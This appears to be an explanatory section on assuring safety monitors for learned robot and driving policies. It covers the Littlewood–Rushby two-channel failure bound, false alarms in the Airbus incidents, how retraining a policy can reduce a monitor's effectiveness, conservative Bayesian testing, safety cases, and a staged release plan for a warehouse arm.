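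Littlewood and Rushby say testing can support a failure probability of about one in 10,000 demands. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby wanted to justify stronger claims for systems like the one that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup, which can also shut down the reactor by itself, is hard-wired and much simpler.

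The earlier fault tree showed why multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels is unsafe: some situations are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking a different question about the simple channel, namely whether it contains any fault at all that could make it fail. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.
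2. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails.
3. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does.
4. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
5. A fault in the design is either there or not, whatever the current demand. Knowing that the simple channel is imperfect therefore doesn't change the probability that the complex one fails on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

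probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

In practice, assessors don't know pA and pB, and a doubt about the requirements or a shared sensor affects both. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term, C:

probability of system failure ≤ C + PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessors' best estimates. With one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for PA and one in 100 for PB, the bound is 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from C, so a better backup would help only a little.

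The argument holds only if the channels share almost nothing and experts have analysed the simple one thoroughly. If the simple channel fails even once in its final tests, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace it. The bound does not cover hardware failures, which need a separate calculation.

A learned monitor can't be the simple channel, because that channel needs a believable claim of possible perfection. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that failures of learned models are too easy to find for such a claim to be believable. On a robot, the policy is the complex channel, and the simple channel is something like a rule that cuts the power when a scanner beam breaks.

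For a monitor that watches a machine at work, the bound becomes the rate of dangerous actions multiplied by PB, plus a term for shared mechanisms. In the earlier fault tree, the policy commanded a dangerous movement every 10 hours. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible. Even a PB of one in 10,000 gives one unprotected event per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit for level d, so a manufacturer still can't use a simple monitor to excuse a policy that often does dangerous things. That figure is an average over two possibilities, a 99.99% chance that the monitor never misses and a 0.01% chance that, in the worst case, it misses every time.

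#### Needless activations

Adding a second channel that can stop the machine also adds its needless stops. Littlewood and Rushby bound these in the same way, by multiplying the rate of needless stops that an imperfect monitor would cause by the probability that it is imperfect in this respect. The total risk of a monitored machine is then:

risk ≤ (cost of a missed failure × rate of missed failures) + (cost of a needless activation × rate of needless activations)

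If a needless activation is dangerous, they suggest the monitor's probability of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million. Testing can relax this requirement by showing that needless activations would be rare even if the monitor had a fault.

Two Airbus incidents illustrate the problem. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had followed its specification by treating roll rates above 40 degrees per second as proof of faulty data and triggering a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. In 2005, two engines of an A340 lost power because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. An independent low-fuel warning existed, but another computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest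 that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

Proving the monitor's code correct would not have prevented either incident, because the fault was in what the designers chose to check. In a robot cell, a light curtain may respond correctly to a broken beam and still not protect a technician who is already inside.

### When the policy changes

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show why it is unsafe to test a monitor once and multiply its miss rate by the failure rate of each new policy, instead of testing the monitor and policy together.

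Researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions as training progressed. A safety monitor, written as a conventional program, used LiDAR and braked if the car was about to hit something. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed every run with the monitor, enabled its braking in the last two seconds before each crash, and counted how many crashes it prevented.

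The table compares the second and fifth versions at two levels of traffic.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Crashes that the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
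| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more when both ran with it. Training had mostly removed the crashes the monitor could prevent. Anyone who assumed the monitor was still as effective as before would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate across all traffic levels by 39%.

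These numbers don't carry over to real vehicles. The car was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres, and the researchers trained it only once. The monitor also raised false alarms on at least 0.4% of simulation steps, or about one every 25 seconds, and the set-up prevented those alarms from causing accidents. The experiment is enough to show that the effect can happen, which is all Terrosi and colleagues claim.

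The effect can occur even if the monitor still catches the same share of each kind of failure. Suppose a robot arm has 90 drops and 10 jams in a month, and the monitor catches 95% of drops but only 20% of jams. It misses 4.5 drops and 8 jams, or 12.5 failures. After retraining, the arm has 10 drops and 16 jams in a month. That is 74% fewer failures, but the monitor now misses 13.3 of them.

What an operator must retest depends on the change:

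| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New policy version | Detection on its own failures, false alarms on its successes, timing if it moves differently, and any recovery move that returns control to it |
| New monitor version | Detection and false alarms, then timing on the robot |
| New stock, lighting or site | Detection and false alarms, and whether the safety sensors still see people |
| New gripper or heavier loads | Stopping distance, timing and recovery moves |

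A new monitor can take much less work to check than a new policy. If the monitor uses only data that the robot has already logged, engineers can test it on old recordings of the policy it will monitor. They can't test a new policy this way, because recordings of an old policy can't show how the new one will fail.

Some evidence still applies after the policy is updated. The proof for a Simplex backup holds for any policy that stays within the assumed speeds and accelerations. A stopping distance measured at the arm's maximum speed and load also remains valid, as long as something other than the policy enforces those maximums.

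### Counting evidence from before the trial

The zero-failure bound leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge by starting from a prior (a description of how likely each possible failure rate seemed beforehand) and updating it with the results. However, when a test contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

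Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor states only a goal ε for the failure rate and the confidence θ that the system meets it. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is below a limit p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

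In this worst case, a good system barely meets its goal and a bad one barely exceeds the limit, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues apply a method that accounts for prior confidence to the claim that a self-driving car kills people no more often per mile than human drivers do. The standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. With theirs, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Vehicles with modest targets in restricted areas need far fewer miles. For example, showing that a vehicle fails no more than once per 1,000 miles takes fewer than 1,000 miles with strong prior confidence.

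Applying the formula to a monitor, with a goal of missing one failure in 1,000 and a limit of one in 100, gives:

| Confidence beforehand that the monitor meets its goal | Failures needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Zero-failure bound, no prior | 299 |

A single miss greatly increases the evidence needed by an assessor who started out confident. If the monitor's miss rate can't be lower than one in a million, one miss raises the requirement from 83 failures to about 990. A monitor with a rate near that limit should hardly ever miss, so one miss is strong evidence that its rate is higher.

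A figure of 90% would be hard to defend for a learned monitor. The figure should reflect how often similar monitors with similar test results turned out to meet such a goal, and published monitors miss far more than one failure in 1,000. The method is more useful for simple, well-analysed channels.

Salako and Muhammad extend the method to monitors that can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, and show that vague records can create false confidence. Suppose a monitor makes one error after a long clean run. If the log shows only that an error occurred, further clean operation can restore the calculated confidence. If the log shows which kind it was, worst-case confidence can fall to zero and stay there however long the monitor then runs without error, because an assessor who has evidence only about the combined error rate can't rule out that a good monitor would never make that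 kind of error. The remedy is to log misses and false alarms separately and to collect prior evidence about each.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much testing carries over to a new version or a new city. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the earlier testing counts. If they are 99% confident, the new version must be driven about 19 million miles in addition to the original 69 million. Given the results of Terrosi and colleagues, an assessor can't be certain of this when a policy is retrained and its old monitor is kept.

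### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with the events to prevent and how often each is tolerable, breaks these down into smaller claims, and links each claim to evidence. Here it is meant to combine results that would otherwise stay in separate reports, such as a scanner's certificate, a log of false alarms and a proof about braking.

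For a warehouse arm, part of the safety case might read: "The arm will not strike a person, because the scanner detects anyone who enters, the controller then cuts the power, and the arm stops before the person can reach it." Each of these three reasons has its own evidence. The third relies on a stopping distance measured with the heaviest permitted load, so the case also has to state what prevents someone from giving the arm a heavier one.

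A good case also lists its defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail. One example is a mirror-finished carton that hides a person from the scanner. Looking for defeaters is probably more valuable than adding evidence for claims nobody doubts.

A safety case should include the assumptions behind any proof it uses. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, prove that their monitor doesn't overestimate the probability that a system will stay safe. The proof requires a model that covers everything the system might do, and a state estimator whose stated uncertainty is accurate. In tests on simulated water tanks, both their model and their monitor erred on the side of caution. For a robot with cameras, the accuracy of the state estimator would itself be a major claim.

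The evidence also has to cover the conditions where the robot will be used. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates its confidence as evidence arrives. In a warehouse, the situations might be low sun, the night shift and glossy packaging. A monitor with a low average miss rate can still perform poorly in one of them, but showing a miss rate below 1% in each of the three would take 897 robot failures, compared with 299 for a single overall rate.

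### A release plan for one warehouse arm

Suppose a robot arm moves goods from bins to cartons. In a ten-hour day it makes 1,000 picks from 50 bin loads, and 5% of picks fail. A certified scanner and safety controller protect people, and the safety assessment relies on them alone. A learned task monitor stops the arm when a pick is likely to damage goods.

The operator wants the monitor to miss fewer than 10% of failures, counting late alarms as misses. Its false-alarm rate must be below 2%, the assumed break-even rate for this arm. These targets are modest because nobody's safety depends on the monitor.

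| Stage | Length | Condition for advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Staged faults, no production | 3 days | All 59 test stops by the scanner are within the calculated distance, and the monitor responds in time to at least 9 of 10 tries at each of six staged failures |
| Silent running | 10 days | At most 20 misses in 300 failures and at most 4 false alarms in 500 successes |
| Supervised operation | 10 days | No damage caused by 299 interventions, and at least 50% less damage to goods than in silent running |
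| Person on call | 20 days | At most 175 calls for help in 200 hours |
| Normal operation | no limit | Weekly checks |

The conditions in the middle three stages give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the false-alarm rate is below 2%, fewer than 1% of interventions do damage, and the arm needs help less than once an hour. To limit clustering, the operator counts at most one failure, one success and one intervention from each bin load. The 59 test stops show only that the stopping function fails less than 5% of the time, so they are a check on the installation and can't replace the certificate.

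From supervised operation onwards, the monitor runs silently on a random tenth of picks. In a five-day week that gives about 475 successes and 25 failures with known outcomes. The conditions for withdrawal are:

- If the arm touches a person, or the scanner or controller fails to stop it when it should, the arm goes out of service until engineers have found and fixed the cause. One event is enough.
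- If an intervention damages goods or equipment, the monitor goes back to silent running until engineers have fixed the intervention.
- If the week's silent picks include 12 or more false alarms, or six or more misses, the monitor goes back to silent running.

If the true rate of false alarms is 1%, the weekly count would reach the limit of 12 by chance about once in five years. If the rate rose to 4%, the count would reach the limit in about 96% of weeks. The limit of six misses is less sensitive because there are so few failures. If the miss rate rose to 30%, misses would reach that limit in about 80% of weeks.

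The monitor must return to silent running whenever the policy is updated, even if the new version does better in every test. The three stages before normal operation take 40 working days, so with monthly updates the monitor would never finish its trials. If a better policy failed on only 1% of picks, silent running alone would take about 33 working days, because only about nine bin loads a day would contain a failure. The operator would then have to update less often or accept a weaker claim about the monitor.
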